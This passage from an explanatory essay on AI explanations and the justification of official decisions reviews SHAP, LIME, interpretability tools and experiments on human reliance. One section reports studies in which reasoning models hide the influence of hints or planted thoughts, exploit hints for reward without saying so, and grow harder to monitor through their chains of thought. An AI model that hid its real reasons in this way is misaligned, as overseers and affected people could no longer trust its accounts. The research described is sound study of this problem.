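SHAP compares an applicant with the average applicant. LIME, the other common method, looks at what happens close to the applicant. It makes many slightly altered copies of his data, runs the model on each copy, and finds the simple formula that best matches the resulting scores:

imitation score = constant + w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input + …

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) are the explanation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) measures how well the formula imitates the model by the average squared gap between the formula's scores and the model's scores on the altered copies.

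Suppose a lender's model scores how likely people are to repay, and one part of the score depends only on income. This part rises by 0.075 for every extra €10,000 until it reaches 0.50 at €100,000. Then it falls by 0.025 for every extra €10,000, perhaps because many of the highest earners are self-employed and have irregular incomes. Its average across all applicants is 0.30. For a man who earns €110,000 it is 0.475, and the methods give these results:

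| Method | Result for income | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | +0.175 | His income raises his score compared with the average applicant's |
| LIME, with copies earning €100,000 to €120,000 | −0.025 per €10,000 | Earning slightly more would lower his score |
| LIME, with copies earning €60,000 to €160,000 | +0.011 per €10,000 | Over this wider range, higher incomes tend to raise the score |

All three results are correct. One lender could tell him that his high income helped him and another that it was starting to count against him, and both could cite a standard method. With LIME, the answer also depends on how far the copies may differ from the original, which someone has to choose. Random sampling can add more disagreement, as in Martens and colleagues' credit example.

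The example also shows that even an exact SHAP value is not enough to determine whether a pay rise would raise or lower the man's score. Suppose the income part of a second model always rises with income, but is also 0.475 at €110,000 and 0.30 on average. His SHAP value for income is +0.175 under both models, but a pay rise would lower his score under the first and raise it under the second. To find out which would happen, someone has to run the model again with a higher income.

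### Whether an attribution can show that a decision was wrong

People who want explanations so that applicants can challenge decisions often imagine a case like that of a woman who is refused a loan and learns from LIME that asking for more money would have improved her chances. She thinks this is backwards, so she seems to have found a mistake in the model.

Suppose LIME's formula indicates that asking for a larger loan helps an applicant, and she objects that it should never help. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if she is right, and the formula imitates the model closely enough, the model must give a wrong probability to somebody whose data are close to hers. The model may still be right about her. Even a wrong probability can leave the decision unchanged, for instance if the model puts someone's chance of repaying at 20% instead of 30% and the lender requires 80%.

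Counterfactual explanations can show a little more. The disability applicant's caseworker might learn that the adviser would have recommended the allowance for an otherwise identical man who had been to a hospital. If a hospital visit should make no difference, the adviser is wrong about one of the two men, but that may be the hypothetical man rather than the applicant. If the visit should make a difference, the adviser may be right about both. Small differences can matter. For example, a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the older one can legally take on the debt.

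The third method in the paper, Anchors, gives a rule that nearly always produces the same decision for people similar to the applicant. It has the same weakness, because a conflict between the rule and common sense proves only that the model is wrong about someone in that group. Most models make some mistakes, so this is a weak reason to overturn any one decision.

The proofs are less damaging to explanations than the paper's title suggests, because they address only whether a decision was accurate by the decision maker's own standards. The three researchers deliberately leave those standards unchallenged. An applicant who learns that his postcode raised his score can object that the agency had no right to count it, even if the prediction was accurate.

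They also name three kinds of evidence that can show more, and none of them is a feature attribution:

- Equally good models disagree about the person. Suppose an agency trains ten models in the same way, changing only arbitrary settings, and they are about equally accurate. Seven recommend refusing the man and three recommend paying him. If refusal is right, three models are wrong about him, and if payment is right, seven are. A model chosen at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.
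- The model used false information. If the two earlier refusals belong to another man with the same name, someone can correct the entry and run the model again. The researchers want applicants to be able to try a limited number of such corrections themselves.
- The model never saw something decisive, such as an occupational therapist's recent finding that the man cannot lift a saucepan.

The first kind has a gap that matters for the allowance. Disagreement among the ten models is a warning, but all ten might agree and still be wrong about him, because none of them measures whether he can cook.

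### What language models leave out

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of planting hints in questions to a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added biases, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic repeated the test with six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the detail in a chain did not indicate that it was complete. Training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates somewhat and then stopped helping. When training instead taught models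 to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These results support Barez and colleagues' claim that a chain of thought does not count as an explanation by default.

Young then tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, from nine developers. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, some on general academic subjects and some on graduate-level science, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer. This happened 10,276 times, and in 3,115 of those cases, about 30%, the chain of thought did not acknowledge the hint's influence. The rate of acknowledgement depended heavily on the kind of hint:

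| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The two kinds that models acknowledged least are also the most like what a benefits file contains, since two earlier refusals are the agency's own previous answers and a doctor's letter is an expert's opinion. These percentages come from exam questions rather than disability claims, so nobody should apply them directly to caseworkers. But they give the agency a reason to test whether earlier refusals influence its adviser without appearing in what the adviser writes.

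The models also varied widely. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of influential hints, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge more. An agency therefore learns little about the model it uses from an average across models or a result for another model by the same developer.

The figures also depend on the judging method. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases first and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The overall rate was 69.7% with the main method and 82.6% with the second, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The two methods differ in how they treat a chain of thought that mentions the professor but presents the answer as the model's own working. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's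 study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model mentions a sentence researchers planted, not that the rest of its account is true. Another of Young's hints added no text and just moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison. The order of documents in a real file might influence a model in a similar way, and the study gives no usable estimate of how often a model would mention that influence.

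### What reaches the person reading

A caseworker may never see the chain of thought, because many systems show only the final answer with a short explanation written for the user. Young searched chains of thought and final answers for words connected with the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, used such words in 93% of its chains and in none of its final answers.

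Young concludes that the models suppress what they have recognised. Part of the gap may instead be because the questions required a single choice, which encouraged short replies. That can't explain the whole gap, because Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in 79.9% of its final answers to the same questions. Word searches are also a crude measure. Still, the adviser's paragraph about the therapist's report is a final answer, so caseworkers should expect it to leave out more than the text the model wrote first.

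*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted thoughts in models' chains of thought. One test inserted the thought that the model should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. A more extreme version inserted the thought that the model hated humans and Einstein was one. The planted reasoning changed what the models wrote, but they did not mention it when explaining their answers. This failure differs from omitting a hint because the chain of thought contains the real influence and the model's later account leaves it out. An agency that asks its AI adviser afterwards why it recommended refusal gets the later account.

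### Newer models write down less

Young's models date from 2025 and early 2026, and current ones may be harder to check in this way. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and OpenAI colleagues (2026) studied how much models can work out without writing anything down, and how far they can control what their chains of thought contain. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can increase the second. The researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

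Anthropic has seen signs of this in its own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

These researchers mostly want to catch dangerous behaviour, such as a model covering up something it was told not to do. A monitor can do this well if the chain of thought usually contains some sign of trouble. A caseworker who writes to an applicant to explain the system's score needs a stricter standard, because the explanation has to be right for that applicant.

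### Reading the model's internal activity

If the text a model writes is unreliable, researchers can try to read the numbers inside it instead. Researchers in this field, called interpretability, have adopted more practical goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

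Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, show how this translation works. They record a model's activations, the long list of numbers that represents its internal state at one point in a text. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a written description. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. The researchers train both copies together, so that the descriptions carry as much of the original information as possible. They measure success like this:

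share recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt numbers ÷ error from always guessing the average)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. The systems started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions have helped researchers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

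They also tested whether a description captured something that affected the output. The model was writing a couplet that would normally end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the edited text back into numbers, and used the difference to alter the model's internal state. The rhyme changed to match about half the time, which is decent evidence of a real but imprecise connection between the description and the output.

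But the training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the numbers, even if some of their statements are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions can be right about the theme and wrong about the details. When a text mentioned a dynasty, a description might name a king who did not appear in it. An engineer can treat each description as a lead and check it another way. In a disability case, the allowance may depend on who does the cooking, and the file may say that the man's sister does it. A description might correctly indicate that the model was processing something about cooking but wrongly add that the man does it himself.

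A better translator would still not give a complete account. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a model can readily report and reason with only a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, tools for reading internal activity also did not help predict the effects of edits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

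### What a caseworker can repeat

The caseworker with the score of 0.72 can safely pass on what the system received and what it produced, along with the results of running it again. She should be much more careful with claims about why it produced its output:

| Statement to the applicant | Can she make it? |
|---|---|
| "The system recommended refusal, with a score of 0.72." | Yes |
| "The system's data included two earlier refusals." | Yes, if she has the list of inputs |
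| "With a hospital visit on record and nothing else changed, it would have recommended the allowance." | Yes, if someone ran exactly that test |
| "The lack of a hospital visit added 0.21 to your score." | Only if she explains that this is a SHAP estimate that compares him with the average applicant |
| "The system recommended refusal because the therapist's report says you cook alone." | No, if her only evidence is the system's own paragraph |
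| "Your ethnicity had no effect on the score." | No, even if no explanation mentions it |

The third statement needs extra care with a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time. One changed answer could be chance, so the agency should run both versions many times and report how often each recommendation appeared. The result applies only to the model version the agency tested.

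She can rephrase the fifth statement truthfully by saying that the system's text cited the therapist's report. This tells the applicant where the sentence came from without claiming that the report influenced the score. If she has read the report herself, she can also tell him what it says about his cooking, regardless of any doubts about the model.

The explanation on her screen doesn't establish the last statement, though it seems to. That statement is also the most tempting to make, because an applicant who suspects discrimination will want to hear it. The explanations in the nursing-job experiment never mentioned gender, and an attribution that lists only a postcode may conceal the same problem. She can tell him that ethnicity was not an input, if that is true, and whether the agency has tested for score differences between ethnic groups with similar needs.

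## How explanations change what decision makers do and what others accept

The value of an explanation depends partly on how people use it. A caseworker may know that an explanation can misrepresent the model and still rely on it late in the day, when she has a dozen files left. To study how people use explanations, researchers mostly choose simple tasks, such as judging prices or news claims, because they need to know the right answer to tell whether the advice misled anyone.

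People who see an AI's explanations sometimes make slightly better decisions. This may be because they are better at telling good advice from bad, or just because they agree with the AI more often. Agreeing more often improves decisions as long as the AI is usually right, but it does harm when a person is supposed to catch a mistake.

### Agreeing more often without judging better

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two effects. The researchers recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that was correct on 75% of the listings. Half the participants also got a written explanation of the advice. Separately, half saw the system's conclusions from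 the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

Among people who saw only the overall advice, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points, from 61.8% to 63.9%. Among those who also saw the separate assessments, the share rose by 3.8 points, from 63.1% to 66.9%. The paper calls this a rise in "appropriate reliance". That sounds like better judgement, but here it only means more correct final decisions. Splitting the results by whether the advice was right gives a different impression:

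| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

In 100 listings, the system would be right about 75 times and wrong about 25. Without explanations, people would correctly follow it about 52 times and correctly override it 10 times, making 62 good decisions. With explanations, they would correctly follow it about 56 times and correctly override it 9 times, making 65. The whole gain comes from people following the system more often. If the system had been right only half the time and people had followed it at the same rates, the gain would have shrunk to about one listing in 100.

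The small drop in overriding could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations made people worse at catching errors, but it gives no sign that they made people better either. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments, in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations didn't improve it further.

Always following the system would have produced the right answer 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups managed. Participants overrode it in about 30% of their decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. The caseworker can't simply follow the system advising her, as a car buyer might decide to do, because she owes the applicant her own reason and nobody has measured how often that system is right about cooking and washing.

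Showing the separate assessments had a more worrying effect, because people overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%), although they followed correct advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%). The researchers had chosen the listings so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Participants still treated it as confirmation, and when the assessments disagreed, they acted as if they hadn't seen them. A caseworker whose screen shows a breakdown and a paragraph that both favour refusal could likewise mistake them for two independent opinions, even though they come from one system.

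### Reading the explanation instead of the evidence

Unlike car buyers, the caseworker has a file she can open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people can check an AI system's sources. They asked 208 English speakers, recruited online, to assess eight claims, one of which was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw a language model's true-or-false verdict on each claim and its stated certainty, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. With one click, they could open two documents that the model had relied on.

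One group got only the verdict and the certainty score. Another also got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The model was wrong about half the claims:

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

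The differences in the first row are small enough to be chance, so explanations did not measurably increase or reduce overreliance here. The second row matters more for anyone who has to give reasons, because many people stopped reading the underlying documents when shown an explanation. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with one document, often seemed enough.

Reading an AI's explanation instead of the source may be an efficient way to check a claim about windmills, but in a benefits office it could make a careful caseworker rush. If she reads the AI's paragraph about a therapist's report but not the report itself, she may still reach the right decision, but she can't honestly give the report as her reason. An Australian minister lost in court for much the same reason after he left the submissions about the Hindmarsh Island bridge to his staff.

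Encouragingly, all but three of the study's 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked links to outside websites. Putting the evidence in the same window probably helped, although participants also had up to five minutes for each claim and little else to do.

People who trusted the system more, according to a questionnaire at the end, tended to say they had used its explanations (a correlation of 0.26), and those who trusted it less tended to say they had used the evidence (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, with trust accounting for about 7% of the variation in how often people used explanations and 8% for evidence. Sun (2026) relabels the trust questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance" in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment. The questionnaire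 recorded an attitude, and the share of wrong verdicts that people used barely changed, so the new label could mislead readers into thinking the result shows that explanations make people follow wrong advice.

Sun also reports that participants used the AI's verdict less often when they had used the evidence. It isn't clear which came first. Reading a document may reveal a mistake, but a person who already doubts the system has more reason to read the document. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

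The form of an explanation may matter too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared two ways of explaining advice to tutors and to members of the public who were making decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong advice, with a medium-sized effect (a partial eta squared of 0.086), while highlighting parts of the text had no measurable effect. A plausible explanation is that highlighting sends readers back to the material, while a paragraph of reasoning lets them skip it, but the result alone doesn't establish this. The result also mildly supports giving the caseworker a marked passage in the therapist's report instead of a sentence about it.

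### Reasons that people find agreeable

People don't weigh every reason on its merits, and a reason that fits their own values can make them receptive to a recommendation that doesn't. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who put family first, they might say:

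- turn down the promotion, because being present is how you care for your children
- turn down the promotion, because it keeps you free for a bigger offer later
- take the promotion, because the extra money is how you will care for your family

Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite choice. They picked it 40% of the time, about 10 points more often than the adviser that shared only their decision and 8 points more often than the one that shared both their values and their decision. When they imagined giving the advisers new tasks, they shifted towards the one that shared both. The share who preferred to use none of the advisers ranged from 12% when the task was to give advice to 38% when it was to act on the person's behalf.

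A charitable reading is that someone facing a hard choice may want to hear the best case against her first instinct, in terms she cares about. Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred, not whether the adviser changed their minds or improved their decisions. They also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have leaned the other way from the start.

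*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) measured whether people changed their minds. Its 240 participants ranked three drug company stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. In half the conversations, it framed its arguments around the participant's circumstances and values, without changing the recommendation or the evidence. This framing raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking.

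Yet those participants did not rate the AI as more correct, more trustworthy or better on any of the other four measures, such as intelligence and likeability, although they did report feeling more influenced. If an agency asked its caseworkers to rate a new AI adviser, their ratings could therefore stay the same while their decisions shifted towards its recommendations, and the agency would have to examine the decisions to detect the change.

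Reading an AI's reasons may also make people more comfortable with their decisions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's answers to moral questions had little influence on their own, but participants who also read its reasoning changed their judgements. These participants were more satisfied with their answers than the other groups, perhaps because the answers felt better justified. A caseworker who feels that a decision is justified has less reason to check the case file.

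### Professionals and people under pressure

Most of these participants had no training in the task and nobody to answer to, which is typical. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. Explanations and other measures meant to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

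Experienced people may make the opposite mistake from novices and trust AI too little. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to look for bleeding in the brain. About half (50.8%) said they trusted it when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3.1%) said they did when it disagreed. If they act on this, the software will rarely mislead them but will also rarely correct their mistakes. They had some grounds for doubt, since only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Their behavior may differ from their survey answers, though, and Buijsman's example of recruiters who grew lazy with a more accurate system shows that professionals can also trust too much.

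High agreement between professionals and an AI doesn't show which mistake the professionals are making. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, a small study of specialists who interpret X-rays, the participants' shared diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of 30 examinations. The other four had images of below-average quality. People and software may agree on clear images because both are right, so difficult images are a better test of whether the AI influences people's decisions.

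*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judge whether hotel reviews are genuine, sometimes with a time limit and sometimes with money to lose. The researchers predicted that the threat of losing money would make people use advice more sensibly and that a time limit would do the opposite. Both pressures are familiar to a caseworker with a queue, but neither is the same as having to justify a decision, which requires satisfying a particular audience as well as being right. What the caseworker does will therefore also depend on what she expects that audience to accept.

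### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects the advice

Doctors may have to justify their decisions to a jury. Legal scholars had warned that American malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor either follows the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose. Either way, the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

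Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, so the physicians stand in for the people whose opinion would matter there. These are the average ratings, by when the researchers ran each survey:

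| Advice and response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

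In all four groups, a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose was rated lower than one who accepted it. The gap among Americans was 1.90 points in 2020 but 0.71 in 2023. The later study recruited people through a different survey company, so it is hard to tell how much opinion changed.

The two middle rows are the most relevant to justification. Both doctors gave the unusual dose and both patients were harmed, but German physicians and Americans judged the doctor who had followed the AI's advice less harshly. They treated the recommendation as a partial excuse, though the experiment didn't test any explanations for the recommendation. German adults judged the two doctors almost the same.

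When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the later study found no meaningful difference in any group between accepting and rejecting the advice. So a doctor gained no clear protection by choosing the standard treatment.

Radiologists face a similar problem. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors and judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. A radiologist who missed something that an AI had found could fare worse than one who had used no AI. Telling participants the AI's error rates softened this judgement, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

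These results complicate the idea that having to answer for a decision makes people think harder. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues expect an official who must give reasons to slow down and choose something she can defend. But if a reviewer is likely to blame her for disagreeing with the adviser, following its advice may be the easiest decision to defend. The pressure to justify herself could then lead her to sign the recommendation.

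Two features of the experiments limit this worry. The patient was harmed in every story, so a doctor who had rejected the AI's advice looked wrong in hindsight. The cancer experiments varied the advice and the doctor's response, but not the reasons she gave. A doctor who could point to something in the patient's file that the AI had overlooked might be judged much more favorably. The finding about error rates also suggests that people will accept disagreement with an AI system once they know how often it is wrong. If the agency published its AI adviser's error rate, the caseworker would be in a stronger position to overrule the AI.

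Tribunals and courts may also think differently from jurors. A Canadian judge applying *Vavilov* would ask whether the caseworker's reasons dealt with the evidence and the statute. If the caseworker's letter ignored washing, agreement with a score would not make up for the omission.

### What people accept when a decision goes against them

The person who receives the letter is a different audience. He may never meet a judge, so much of the explanation's effect is on whether he accepts the decision or contests it.

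*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, summarises an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On seven-point scales, explanations raised confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when people read how the AI worked and 4.33 when they read how it had reached its recommendation.

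The researchers attribute much of the increase in trust to a feeling of being respected, which fits the argument that giving people reasons treats them as able to understand those reasons. The effects are large for a few sentences of text. But the participants only imagined a loss, and someone who has actually lost his allowance may be harder to win over.

Courts might welcome fewer appeals, but whether that is good depends on who stops appealing. Suppose an agency refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and without explanations half of each group would appeal. Two invented explanations could then have these effects:

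| | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50 |
| Soothing explanation | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 40 |
| Informative explanation | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 38 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by about the same amount, but the soothing one leaves more mistakes uncorrected than giving no explanation does. Researchers can't detect this difference if they measure only the overall wish to appeal. Studies that count how often people agree with an AI adviser, without checking whether the advice was right, have the same limitation.

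Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how much content a reason needs. They showed 4,250 German adults three official refusals: an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. For some participants an official had made the decision, and for others a fully automated system had. The letters contained no reason or one of four kinds. This is how much each kind raised the fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with no reason:

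| What the letter said | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria for such decisions | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria and why this person was refused | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Telling people that an authority followed the regulations made its decisions seem fairer, even though this is an empty statement, since every authority is supposed to do that. Reasons about the individual case increased perceived fairness two to four times as much, so the content of the explanation mattered. These reasons also shrank the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions from about half a point or more to about 0.2 points.

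The student's case is less reassuring. When a human had made the decision, participants rated the empty sentence higher than the general criteria, and no lower than the reasons about the student's own application. People may give a university the benefit of the doubt if they assume that somebody read the file. They could assume the same about a letter signed by the caseworker, even if she hadn't read it.

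People also want things that no explanation can provide. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US to discuss AI systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. Participants expected AI to apply rigid criteria and do mechanical tasks well, but to be largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They wanted what the researchers call negotiability, the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and find a way around the system.

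Those workshops took place in 2019, before most people had talked to a chatbot, and the participants were reacting to hypothetical systems. But the complaint still applies to South Africa's relief grant, where software could count a loan as income. An applicant might now be able to tell her story to a chatbot, but the decision would be negotiable only if the chatbot could change it or pass her case to somebody who could.

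### Telling a true explanation from a satisfying one

None of these studies of decision subjects compared true explanations with false ones. Henning and Langenbach wrote all the letters themselves, so there was no real decision for the reasons to match. The Dublin experiment compared having an explanation with having none. The results show that people respond to explanations, but not whether they would notice a false one.

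The closest evidence is discouraging because Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanation persuaded even experts in law and criminal justice, who could not compare it with the classifier.

People do better when they can check an explanation against something else. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants noticed when an explanation didn't match the documents beside it, and one wrote that the explanations let them "spot errors in the AI's logic". When participants couldn't check, they relied on superficial features. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some people treated documents that contained statistics as more credible, although they didn't know where the numbers came from.

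The applicant can check some things too. If his letter says that he cooks alone, he knows whether that is true. But he can't detect a made-up account of how the decision was made, and neither could CK, the woman refused a phone contract in Austria. So it makes little sense to ask applicants whether an explanation is faithful to the model, though they may be the best judges of whether its facts are right.

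### The reasons people write

Courts and applicants see a decision maker's reasons, but experiments rarely grade them. All 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review measured whether people followed AI advice appropriately, and 20 also collected opinions, such as how much people trusted the system. The car buyers clicked "reasonable" or "overpriced". Warren and colleagues asked for written comments, but sorted them into themes to learn how people had used the system. They didn't ask participants to justify a verdict to the person who had made the claim, or assess how well participants could do so.

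This leaves a large gap, because people can make a good decision but give poor reasons for it, or the reverse. Suppose two caseworkers rightly refuse the same applicant. One writes that he cooks and washes unaided on most days and cites the evidence for both. The other writes that he cooks alone but doesn't mention washing. An experiment that records only the decision would score them the same, while a tribunal might uphold the first caseworker's decision and send the second's back.

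Explanations could even move the two outcomes in opposite directions. A fluent adviser might not help caseworkers catch its mistakes, as with the car prices, but still help them write more convincing letters. The agency would make as many wrong refusals as before, but they would be harder for applicants to recognise and for reviewers to overturn. Researchers who graded only the letters would count this as a success.

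## Designing and testing explanations that support justification

To support justification, an AI adviser's explanation has to accurately describe what the system did and direct the caseworker to facts that the statute treats as reasons. Several recent designs are meant to do both, but most work best when someone has already settled what the rule means.

### Letting a logic solver decide

VERDICT, a system built at Stanford and three other institutions, decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A trial might require stage IV cancer, for example, or kidney function within a certain range. Most systems for this task have a language model read the patient's record, announce an answer and write an explanation, but nothing ties the explanation to the answer. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes how VERDICT uses language models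 mainly to translate. They turn the trial's conditions into a logical formula, then look for each condition in the patient's record and label it:

- observed, if the record settles it
- imputed, if the record is silent and a written policy supplies a value
- unresolved, if neither does

A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then derives the decision.

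The rule for the disability allowance would look like this:

entitled = cannot cook unaided on most days OR cannot wash unaided on most days

Suppose the file shows that the man cooks but has no information about washing. The solver searches for a value of the missing condition that would satisfy the rule, finds one, and returns "entitled" with its assumption that he cannot wash unaided. If the agency's policy is to treat unreported difficulties as absent, the solver returns "not entitled" and lists the imputed value. In both cases the caseworker can see that the result depends on something nobody has checked, which a fluent paragraph about his cooking would hide.

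VERDICT also finds the pivotal conditions, the smallest set of changes that would reverse the result. This gives the researchers a test of faithfulness. They alter the record so that the stated conditions no longer hold, run the system again, and count how often the decision changes:

flip rate = decisions that reverse ÷ decisions tested

Systems that relied on language models alone had flip rates between 26.6% and 65.0% on patients they had rejected, so even the best of them still rejected more than a third of those patients after every stated reason was removed. VERDICT's 100% flip rate isn't directly comparable, because it is a mathematical result about its logical formulas rather than a measurement on patients' records. The measured rates are also rough, because a language model rewrote the records and a clinician who checked a sample found only about 80% of the changes valid.

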